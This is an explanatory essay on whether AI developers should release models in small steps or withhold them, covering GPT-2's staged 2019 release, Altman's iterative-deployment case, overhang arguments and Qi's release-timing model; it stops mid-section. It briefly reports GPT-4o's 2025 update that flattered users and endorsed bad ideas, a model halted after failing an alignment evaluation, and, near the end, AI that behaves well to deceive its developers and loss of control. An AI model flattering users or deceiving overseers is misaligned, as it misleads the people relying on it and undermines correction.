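# Releasing AI models in small steps or holding them back: which is safer, and why the size of the step matters

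## What releasing a model in steps means, and the first trial of it with GPT-2

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide whether to let people outside the company use it, and if so, when and in what form. The decision is easy at the extremes. Nobody worries much about releasing a better spelling corrector, and hardly anyone would defend releasing a system that gave any user a workable route to a mass-casualty weapon. Most models lie somewhere between. They are relatively harmless, meaning that they make mistakes and some people will misuse them, but their foreseeable harms fall far short of mass casualties or of humans losing control of the system.

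Developers disagree about whether and how to release new AI models. Some favour iterative deployment, which means frequently releasing models that are each a little more capable than the last, so that people find problems while they are still small. Others would withhold certain models. A third group objects to delaying release while development continues inside the company, because the next model released will then be further ahead of the one users had before. That difference in ability is the capability step, and much of the dispute is about its size.

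### Forms of release, and which of them a developer can undo

A trained language model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Releasing a model means making it usable by people outside the company that built it. The two main ways to do this are to publish the weights, so that anyone can copy the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, or to keep the weights on the company's servers and let people send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). Internal deployment, where the company's own staff use the model, for instance to do AI research, is not release. It may start well before any release and continue without one.

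A developer has two options between releasing a model fully and not releasing it at all. Under limited access, only chosen users, such as security firms, get the model while the public waits. In a staged release, the developer starts with a weaker version or a smaller audience, and the full release follows.

A developer cannot recall open weights once other people have copied them. A company that serves its model through an interface can block an abusive user, add a filter or switch the model off, although it cannot take back text the model has already produced. The same is true of limited access if the chosen users go through an interface. If they hold the weights, the company has to rely on their contracts and their security. In a staged release, how much the developer can undo depends on the form of each stage. A developer who publishes weights at every stage can undo none of them and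 can only choose not to take the next step.

A developer can lose that option too. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

A model is harmless in absolute terms if nobody can do much damage with it, whereas its marginal risk is low if it adds little to the damage people could already do with existing models and tools. Publishing a harmful program, such as one that writes good phishing emails, changes little if an equivalent is already a free download. Conversely, the first model of its kind may be weak and still add more risk than a stronger successor, since nobody had anything like it before. Marginal risk also drops whenever another developer publishes something comparable. A long series of releases, each adding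 little, can therefore leave the public with a model that no developer would have published in one go.

### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019, and why

The first well-known trial of staged release with a language model began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, then a small AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It had more than ten times the parameters and training data of its predecessor. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. But it repeated itself, changed topic without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it could do badly on technical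 ones.

OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Jack Clark, the laboratory's policy director, forecast that the technology would take "one or two years" to mature enough to be used for disinformation or propaganda, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish*. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper, a version of the model with 124 million parameters, and the code for generating text from that version.

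OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that its decision would limit how many organisations could publish one at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. Its larger argument was that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, as biotechnology and computer security already had, and that GPT-2 could offer lessons for later models.

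The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, published a detailed objection to that phrase before the end of the month. It criticised how OpenAI had withheld the model, but left open whether withholding it was correct. In computer security, responsible disclosure means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a product keeps quiet until someone has patched it, and then publishes. OpenAI had named no date, and no vendor could patch people's readiness to believe a plausible news story. The EFF concluded that no finite delay would lessen the risk, because powerful institutions would rebuild the model anyway and most people would understand it poorly in the meantime.

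The EFF also complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, while independent researchers who might have checked the claims had no access. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. The EFF objected that OpenAI had provided a list of bullet points instead of a risk assessment. It also worried that a prominent lab abandoning open publication on its own might encourage others to do the same, in a field where computing power was already concentrated in a few companies. It asked OpenAI to give the full model to academics, at least.

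The EFF was right about the missing date, and OpenAI's next move partly addressed that criticism. The EFF's broader claim that no delay could help was harder to judge in advance.

### Four sizes in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced the open-ended withholding with two mechanisms. One was staged release, which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with a pause after each stage to study the effects. The other was a form of limited access: partners in AI and security research received the two largest models while the public waited. The table shows the stages. (OpenAI's first announcements gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million; the figures below are its later ones.)

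| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a first method for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release so far, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A trained detector of GPT-2 text |

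Each new model had two to three times as many parameters as the one before it. Going straight from the smallest model to the largest would have increased the number more than twelvefold.

OpenAI's reasoning for the May stage used both senses of harmlessness. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but substantially less risky than the full model, which is a judgement about the model itself. It also thought that many others could already train something similar, which is a judgement about marginal risk. Other factors it weighed included how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and what misuse it had seen.

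OpenAI hoped to use the pauses between releases to check the models for bias and prepare for misuse, while the public grew used to such systems, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University. Four universities and institutes did much of the work. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied the use of GPT-2 by extremists. The University of Oregon devised tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether GPT-2's text could still be detected after the model was fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower body of text.

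OpenAI chose these partners itself. The Stanford report points out that when a developer does this, outside auditors may fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets a model first.

### What the partners found

The Cornell research was the most directly relevant to fears about fake news. In August 2019, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show readers, to imitate a modern disinformation operation. The 72% is therefore a result for a human working with the model, and weaker evidence of what the model could do unsupervised. OpenAI said at the time that results like this made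 it more cautious.

By November, Cornell had run a survey that asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step up roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to release the full model. That seems fair by this measure, since the full model added little for anyone who already had the 774-million model. But a disinformation campaign depends on more than how believable its text is, and the survey did not measure what such a campaign would cost or how far it would spread.

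The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the resulting models produced synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that the misuse was possible but not that anyone was attempting it.

Detection was the weak point. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s and did worse on fine-tuned models. The detector it published in November identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. High accuracy matters because a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

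This result partly supports the EFF. Nine months of work by OpenAI and its partners had not produced anything like a patch, and OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew. But the research also gave a reason to release larger models sooner, since detectors trained on their output were more accurate and more robust. However, OpenAI acknowledged that publishing a detector helps people who want to evade it.

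OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI could have missed cases, though, because people who download the weights run them on their own computers, and the developer has no record of what they do. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat.

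### Copies of the withheld model

Other groups were meanwhile building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the one OpenAI was holding back. Several groups chose to limit what they released. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Grover, a model built to write and detect fake news, in stages, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator.

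A student named Connor Leahy came close to ending the experiment early. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using free computing time from Google, about 200 hours of his own work and 600 to 800 euros, and announced that he would publish it on 1 July. He also wrote an essay of about 11,000 words explaining his reasons and asked readers to change his mind. According to the forum post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an hour's conversation with OpenAI staff left him unconvinced, but a researcher at another institute then persuaded him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. The researcher argued that someone would one day build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers should be used to respecting each other's safety concerns and delaying a release without fear of ridicule. Leahy kept the model to himself. It had turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version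 OpenAI had published, and commenters on the post called his gesture symbolic. In an addendum to his own account, Leahy wrote that publishing might still have had some effect and would have undermined his message.

In August 2019, however, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of a full-size copy, which performed much like the original on most of the standard tests of how well a model predicts text. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied, and noted that the two students had never worked on language models before. OpenAI had withheld its training code, so they adapted Grover's. The post argued that a great many others could do the same, and that the strategy of delay wrongly assumed the model was hard to copy. They also argued that large models were the best available way to detect machine-written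 text, so publishing one helped people detect it.

From then on the full-strength model was in effect public, so OpenAI's own release in November could add very little risk. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

People disagreed about whether the rehearsal was worthwhile. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, thought that withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in releasing such an easily copied model in stages, but some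 value in the precedent. Clark argued that anyone who hopes to build far more powerful systems will need past examples of high-stakes decisions to learn from, and that somebody has to create those examples if none exist.

### What one trial on a weak model can show

The release of GPT-2 shows that a laboratory can announce a schedule, share a model with outsiders under contract, learn something between stages and keep to its plan. It also gives a rough measure of how long one developer can delay access alone, since the first public copy at full size appeared about six months after the announcement. Staged release therefore depends on coordination among developers, a theme of Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. Shevlane considers a scientific field in which people routinely publish their software to be an insecure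 basis for such coordination.

The trial could not show whether the staging prevented any harm. On its own, the absence of visible misuse fits three explanations equally well: the delay gave people time to prepare, GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, or misuse happened where nobody was looking. The Brown copy is slight evidence that GPT-2 was too weak, since a comparable model was free to download for more than two months before OpenAI's final release and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of abuse. These findings can't safely be applied to a model that people could use to do serious damage within a week of its release.

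Some of the forecasts have held up better than others. By 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). The note also relays Clark's reflection, from an essay looking back at the decision, that a person can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right. That is awkward for staged release, because a developer has to choose the length of each pause before knowing when the harm would arrive. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that there is no standard length for these pauses, and that substantial research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

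The term "staged release" has also come to be used more loosely. With GPT-2, it meant publishing the weights of a weaker model before those of a stronger one. Stability AI's plan for Stable Diffusion kept the model the same and changed the form of access. Now that developers offer many of their strongest models only through an interface, the term often just means starting with few users, or without certain features such as fine-tuning, and widening access as problems come to light. Only the GPT-2 approach makes the step in capability smaller for the public. If a company gives its new model to fifty security firms in March and to everyone in June, the firms get three months to prepare, but the public still gets the full increase in capability at once.

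## The case for releasing imperfect models early and in small steps

OpenAI held back GPT-2 as an experiment. Within four years it had made iterative deployment its general policy, and it planned to use the lessons from each imperfect model to build the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one. Releasing weaker versions along the way, he argued, would help the world avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

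### What developers and institutions learn from use

Altman pointed out that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan for a model's effects before anyone uses it. Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly argued that theory alone cannot predict every difficulty in making AI act as people intend, so developers have to test their systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory.

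Release reveals faults that testing misses, largely because of scale. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault, while a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce it about a hundred times daily. Users also put the model to uses that no tester thought of, and some work hard to get round the safeguards.

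In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. It later explained that its standard tests had looked good, but none of them specifically measured flattery. It also admitted that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because the test scores and a small trial with users were positive. The episode supports the case for early release because wide use exposed the fault, but OpenAI might have caught it earlier by listening to its testers.

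If experts can't reliably predict what a model will do in use, they also can't be sure that its harms will be small. OpenAI therefore tests its models before release as well as after, under rules it calls the Preparedness Framework.

Altman also wrote that people, policymakers and institutions need time to understand AI, see its good and bad sides for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulations, and that they should do so while the stakes are relatively low. A bank that has already dealt with clumsy machine-written scams, for example, has trained staff and filters in place when better scams arrive. Society needs wide release to adapt in this way. A developer can learn a good deal about its model from a few thousand chosen users, but schools, courts and banks have little reason to change their habits for a product that hardly anyone can use.

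Altman also expected wide access to produce better research and spread power more evenly. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also linked wide access to more evenly spread power, which it described as the safer future because more people could then help build society's defences.

Supporters of early release often add that withholding a model doesn't stop other people from building it. OpenAI's documents make this argument less directly. In 2023 Altman wrote that stopping the development of AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, but that claim is about research, not the release of a particular model. GPT-2, which two students copied within six months, is better evidence. If rivals are six months behind, a developer that withholds a model gains at most six months and gives up the benefits and lessons of using it during that time.

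But the argument weakens as the developer's lead grows. In October 2026 Altman claimed that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of an interview. If he was right, withholding that model would keep its abilities from Chinese companies' customers for some time, although OpenAI's American competitors may be much closer to matching it.

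### The dispute over what GPT-2 had been

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI explained iterative deployment by saying that it now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, developers could prepare only by practising on weak systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it did when it initially refused to release GPT-2.

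Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the 2019 decision was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. In his view, the caution had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap, and although it probably turned out to be unnecessary, it was not excessive given what OpenAI knew at the time.

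More than one version of the passage exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted OpenAI as calling the caution "disproportionate" and saying it "didn't release" GPT-2. The version on OpenAI's site has "outsized" and "initially didn't release". The word "initially" matters because OpenAI published the whole model after nine months.

Brundage's account of what happened is stronger than OpenAI's. The staged release of GPT-2 was effectively iterative deployment, and OpenAI's stated worries in 2019 were about misuse of that model, not about a sudden leap. But OpenAI's account has some basis, since the company also meant the release as practice for riskier models.

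Brundage was more worried about how the new account would affect later decisions. He thought OpenAI was setting a burden of proof that would make anyone who raised a concern look alarmist, and that the company would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If staged release is part of iterative deployment, a developer can pause between steps without proving that the next model is dangerous, but if it was an overreaction that OpenAI has outgrown, every pause needs a special justification. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that learning through deployment also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. The doctrine could still be right, but that overlap is a reason to want evidence from people who don't profit from releases.

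### Trial and error, and the argument for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky worked out much of the theory behind this position in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Writing about technologies such as chemicals, drugs and nuclear power, he objected to "trial without error", his name for the demand that people prove a new thing safe before anyone may try it. He preferred trial and error, in which people try something, find out what goes wrong and correct it.

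He reasoned that nobody can know all the dangers of a new thing in advance, so a rule against any trial that might do harm comes close to a rule against trying anything. Society then loses the benefits, which often include greater safety, since a new drug or machine may replace a more dangerous one. It also misses what it would have learned from small failures.

Wildavsky described two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting particular dangers and preventing them, while resilience means being able to cope with unexpected damage and recover from it. Anticipation works well when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. When they can't, they may use up their resources guarding against many dangers that never occur and have nothing left for the one that does. General resources, such as wealth, knowledge and adaptable organisations, help with whichever danger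 occurs. Wildavsky thought a society needs both strategies, but that regulators relied far too heavily on anticipation.

The philosopher Robert Goodin had raised a serious difficulty for this view when discussing nuclear power. He argued that learning by trial and error is appropriate only if the errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them promptly. A reactor accident can be enormous, and radiation may cause cancers that doctors discover decades later. Goodin's conditions also apply to AI, and a developer can't meet them just by releasing models often.

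Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, applied the resilience argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new tool. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which keep powerful models in a few hands. In their view, such policies are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper and make society more fragile. If everyone relies on a few companies to contain a capability, one theft or broken safeguard exposes people who had no reason to prepare.

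Narayanan and Kapoor would put more defences where the harm occurs. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is meant for marketing or phishing, but an email provider can check the message for malicious links, whether a person or a model wrote it. This defence also works against copied and foreign models, which the original developer can't control.

Most of the learning from early releases happens among defenders, so this case doesn't rely on the developer learning much from them. But defenders need enough time to adapt. Slow adoption gives workers and employers time to adjust, but it protects less against a small group of criminals, who can start using a new hacking tool the day they get it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same tools, for instance by finding flaws in their own software before attackers do. That answer holds only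 if defenders can repair the flaws quickly enough, so it depends on the evidence about adaptation.

### The overhang argument

Another argument for early release is that holding progress back now may only make it faster later. An overhang is unused potential for progress that builds up during a delay. The argument goes as follows:

1. AI progress depends on computing power, research ideas, money and attention, and some of these keep growing even if developers don't use them fully.
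2. If developers avoid making AI more useful or more impressive, investors and governments underestimate it, and visible progress slows.
3. The unused potential remains. Faster chips and better ideas are waiting for anyone who decides to combine them.
4. Eventually somebody does, money floods in, and AI improves quickly until it has caught up with what was already possible.
5. Society then has to deal in a short time with changes that it could have met over several years.

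Many people at OpenAI held a version of this view in 2023. They thought AGI would be safest if it came early and then improved slowly, partly because an early start would leave less unused computing power for a later jump in capability.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, suggested a rough illustration. Making AI look a year more advanced now might bring very powerful AI only half a year closer, because somebody would have done some of the same work later anyway.

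A made-up timetable shows why this could be worthwhile. Suppose that without any push, AI good enough to teach people useful lessons would arrive in year 4 and dangerous AI six years later, in year 10. A push that puts AI a year ahead would bring the useful systems forward to year 3. The length of the gap would then depend on how far the push also brought forward the dangerous ones.

| Years by which dangerous AI comes sooner | Dangerous AI arrives in year | Years spent with useful AI first |
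|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 (Christiano's illustration) | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

By Christiano's figure, the world loses half a year of preparation overall but gets an extra half-year with systems worth studying. That is a net gain if people learn much more from a capable model than from a weak one. If the push brings dangerous AI a full year sooner, the world loses a year of preparation and gets no extra time with those systems. If it brings dangerous AI more than a year sooner, the world also has less time with them.

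Andrea Miotti and a co-author rejected this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). They argued that anyone who sees a significant chance of catastrophe from AI should regard faster public progress as bad by default, and should make exceptions only on much stronger evidence than a plausible story about avoiding an overhang. They applied the same standard to the claim that somebody else would soon do the work anyway, and argued that speeding up does more harm than it seems to.

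The reply is strong because the bargain depends on a number nobody has measured. A successful release can attract new investors and competitors, who speed up later development and could push that number above one. OpenAI acknowledged a risk of this kind in 2023, when Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. The overhang argument is more convincing for computing power, which accumulates whether or not a particular laboratory releases anything, than for money and attention, which releases help to create.

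### The harms that Altman would accept

In October 2026, an interviewer for Politico's *Decoded* asked Altman how he differed from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of rival company Anthropic. Altman replied that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, as quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. He would refuse a guarantee of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams if it required restricting access, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*. He expects people to do orders of magnitude more good than harm with AI.

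Altman excluded catastrophic risks from this trade, including a serious loss of control over AI. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*, took him to mean that he doesn't believe in such risks. According to the other reports, he is unwilling to take them, which fits better with the rest of the interview. Huxiu reported that he told Politico OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed an internal alignment evaluation. He also supports tests and limits for the most advanced models, but he opposes a licence requirement for models a generation or two behind them, even if some bad things happen without one.

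Altman's case rests partly on a fear of concentrated power. He sees two ways for AI to go badly: humans lose control of it, or a few people gain too much power in the name of safety. He called it "completely unacceptable" for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits. But the plan Amodei proposed in September to slow the most advanced AI involved outside checks and coordination among companies and governments, rather than control by one company, according to Globes' *סם אלטמן*, an Israeli report on the interview. A rule could delay a dangerous model for everyone without giving one company a monopoly.

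Altman's comparison of good and harm also leaves out who bears the harm. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-assisted scam is not compensated when millions of other people write emails faster. Society accepts similar trade-offs with cars, but it also requires insurance, licences and safety standards. Even if Altman's forecast of orders of magnitude more good than harm is right, it doesn't settle how much developers owe the people who are harmed.

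### What has to be true for the case to work

The case for early release depends on five assumptions, and it can fail if any one of them is false.

- Each capability step has to be small, so that lessons from one model still apply to the next. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.
- The harms have to be visible soon after release. Victims of fraud complain, but people may never notice that a chatbot has slowly changed their opinions.
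- The developer has to be able to reverse a release. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because it ran the model on its own servers. Open weights fail this condition, although Altman in 2023 listed open-sourcing models among the ways to promote wider use of AI.
- Society has to adapt faster than new models arrive. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and developers release a new model every three months, the law will be eight models late, however small each step was.
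- No model in the series can be close to a catastrophic level, because people can't learn from an error that they don't survive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, disputed the last of these assumptions in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025). It argued that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone, developers should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that. On this view, uncertainty about the danger is a reason to stop rather than to carry on and learn along the way.

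OpenAI accepts part of this. In 2025 it proposed keeping riskier models in controlled settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools made by the AI instead of the AI itself. It wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a September 2026 essay for OpenAI, calling for extreme caution and writing that the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. OpenAI and MIRI therefore both believe that learning from releases has to stop at some point before catastrophe. MIRI doubts that trial and error is a safe way to approach that point, while OpenAI is relying on its tests to detect it in time.

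## The case for holding models back

MIRI's objection concerns systems that could kill everyone. People also give reasons for withholding much weaker models, and a developer can accept some of them and reject others. For example, the fact that a release can't be undone matters most for open weights, while the pressure to release early arises only when companies compete.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

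A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot withdraw weights it has already published. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), noted that this favours caution, because nobody can accurately predict how people will misuse AI research.

Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals use a model to do $10 million of damage a week, and the developer notices after four weeks. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer switches it off and the damage stops at $40 million. If the developer has published the weights, the damage continues until banks and software makers build a defence. If that takes two years, the total passes $1 billion.

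A developer can also give away more than it intended. The Grover team at first withheld its largest fake-news generator but published detectors of every size, which it had adapted from the generators. Shevlane raises the possibility that an attacker could have reconstructed the generator from a detector. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, also sent the largest generator to researchers who emailed him, after checking their names on Google.

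Crootof herself acknowledges that a strict rule against irreversible steps with unknown consequences would block a great deal of useful research. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues also acknowledged in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, that withholding a model protects the public only until somebody copies it. Zellers thought withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers who couldn't study them would have no defence when an adversary built a better one.

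Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, which is a good reason to demand more evidence before doing so for a model much more capable than any that people can already download.

### Speeding up competitors

A release can make rivals move faster by earning money for the next round of development, showing competitors what is possible, and attracting investors and staff to the field. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) gives recent examples. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on major tests, Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI and moved resources from planned products to the response. Earlier that year, rivals hurried to respond to R1, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that matched one of OpenAI's best on important tests.

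Qi also points out that 29 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These dates come from one company and don't show how fast OpenAI would have moved without competitors. The Code Red is better evidence, because OpenAI changed its plans in response to a competitor's release.

Withholding a model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, since announcing it can be enough to attract imitators. Connor Leahy, the student who tried to copy GPT-2, told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy had given the model a mystique and made copying it more attractive. He also said the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". A developer that wanted to avoid encouraging rivals would have to withhold its results as well as its weights, and outsiders would then know less about what was coming.

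Holding back may make no difference if only one company does it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models' abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that acting alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. This argument is strongest for a company in the middle of the pack. The leader has more influence over its rivals' pace because its releases set the standard they try to match.

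### Why competing firms may release too early

Qi also built a mathematical model of the decision to release. Qi describes the preprint as preliminary, and it has not been peer reviewed, but the model makes the complaint about rushed releases precise enough to examine.

Two companies develop AI systems, and each chooses when to release. In the numerical example:

1. Quality at time t is q = 1 − e^(−t), so it rises from 0 towards 1 with diminishing returns.
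2. The first company to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. If they release together, they split it equally.
3. Later income is worth less, so a company's profit is e^(−0.1t) × q × its market share.
4. Each release does harm of (1 − q)², which falls on the public and which the companies ignore.

A company with no competitor would release at time 2.40, when further improvement stops being worth the wait. With a competitor, each company gains by releasing just before the other. Both keep moving their releases earlier until releasing first with a poor product is no more profitable than releasing second with a good one, which happens at time 0.38. The best time for society is 2.64.

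The table compares possible rules. The times and social values are Qi's, and the qualities follow from the formula above.

| Rule | Release time | Quality at release | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory wait of 0.19 after announcing the model | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.144 |
| No rule | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.109 |
| Voluntary commitments that companies can't break unnoticed | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.702 |
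| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.705 |

The compulsory wait is worse than having no rule. Qi assumes that a company must stop improving its model once it announces the model is ready, just as a drug company can't reformulate a drug during official review. Companies therefore announce earlier to keep their place in the race, and the public gets a worse model on the same date. If companies could keep improving their models during the wait, release would come later and quality would rise. The result is a reason not to freeze a model during review, but it doesn't apply to delays in general.

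A minimum standard avoids the trap because companies can keep working until they meet it. But somebody has to define the standard, and Qi notes that the European bodies writing technical standards for the EU's AI law have repeatedly run late. Competition also weakens staged release, because companies choose fewer and shorter stages as the advantage of being first grows.

The biggest limitation of Qi's calculation is that harm in it always falls as quality rises. That fits a chatbot that invents facts, but a better AI model may be more useful to a criminal. The calculation therefore supports holding back unfinished products but offers little support for withholding a polished model that people could misuse.

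Supporters of early release would also object that the companies in Qi's main model improve their products without learning from users. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and users found it within days. When Qi allows companies to learn from a narrow first release, the best plan is to start with one and widen access later, which is close to what those supporters recommend.

The real-world evidence for the model is thin. Qi predicts that rivals will release at almost the same time, and cites four leading models that came out within 12 days in November 2025. But in the calculation behind the early release date, the company that loses the race waits until time 2.40, which would spread the releases out.

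### Small steps and the missing total

People tend to compare a new model with the last one. If the last one caused no disaster and the new one is only slightly better, releasing it seems reasonable, and the same reasoning applies to the next model. One AI researcher whom Shevlane interviewed wondered at what point in a series of incremental improvements someone should stop publishing, and had no good answer.

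Suppose a developer makes 20 releases, each with an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm. The chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 18%. A reviewer who rejects any release with a risk above 2% would approve all 20, but would reject a single release with an 18% risk.

A sudden step can attract more scrutiny than a series of small ones. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists at CERN studied whether their particle collider could endanger the world. Both projects had an obvious deadline for answering the question, which a gradual series of AI models may lack. Each uneventful release also makes those who worried about it look alarmist, even though it may reveal little about a much stronger successor. Meanwhile, businesses come to depend on the technology, which makes stopping more expensive.

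On the other hand, making the same progress in one large step wouldn't remove the danger. Engineers who take 20 small steps have 20 chances to notice something wrong, and a model that differs only slightly from a familiar one is easier to understand. Engineers can also correct for habituation by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before the series began. Thresholds set in advance, like those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, serve a similar purpose, but only if the developer doesn't relax them when a profitable model comes close to crossing them.

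### When failures stop teaching

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, understand it and survive it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth listed ways this learning can fail. Two were already familiar, a sudden jump in ability and an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers, but he spent most of the essay on more ordinary ones.

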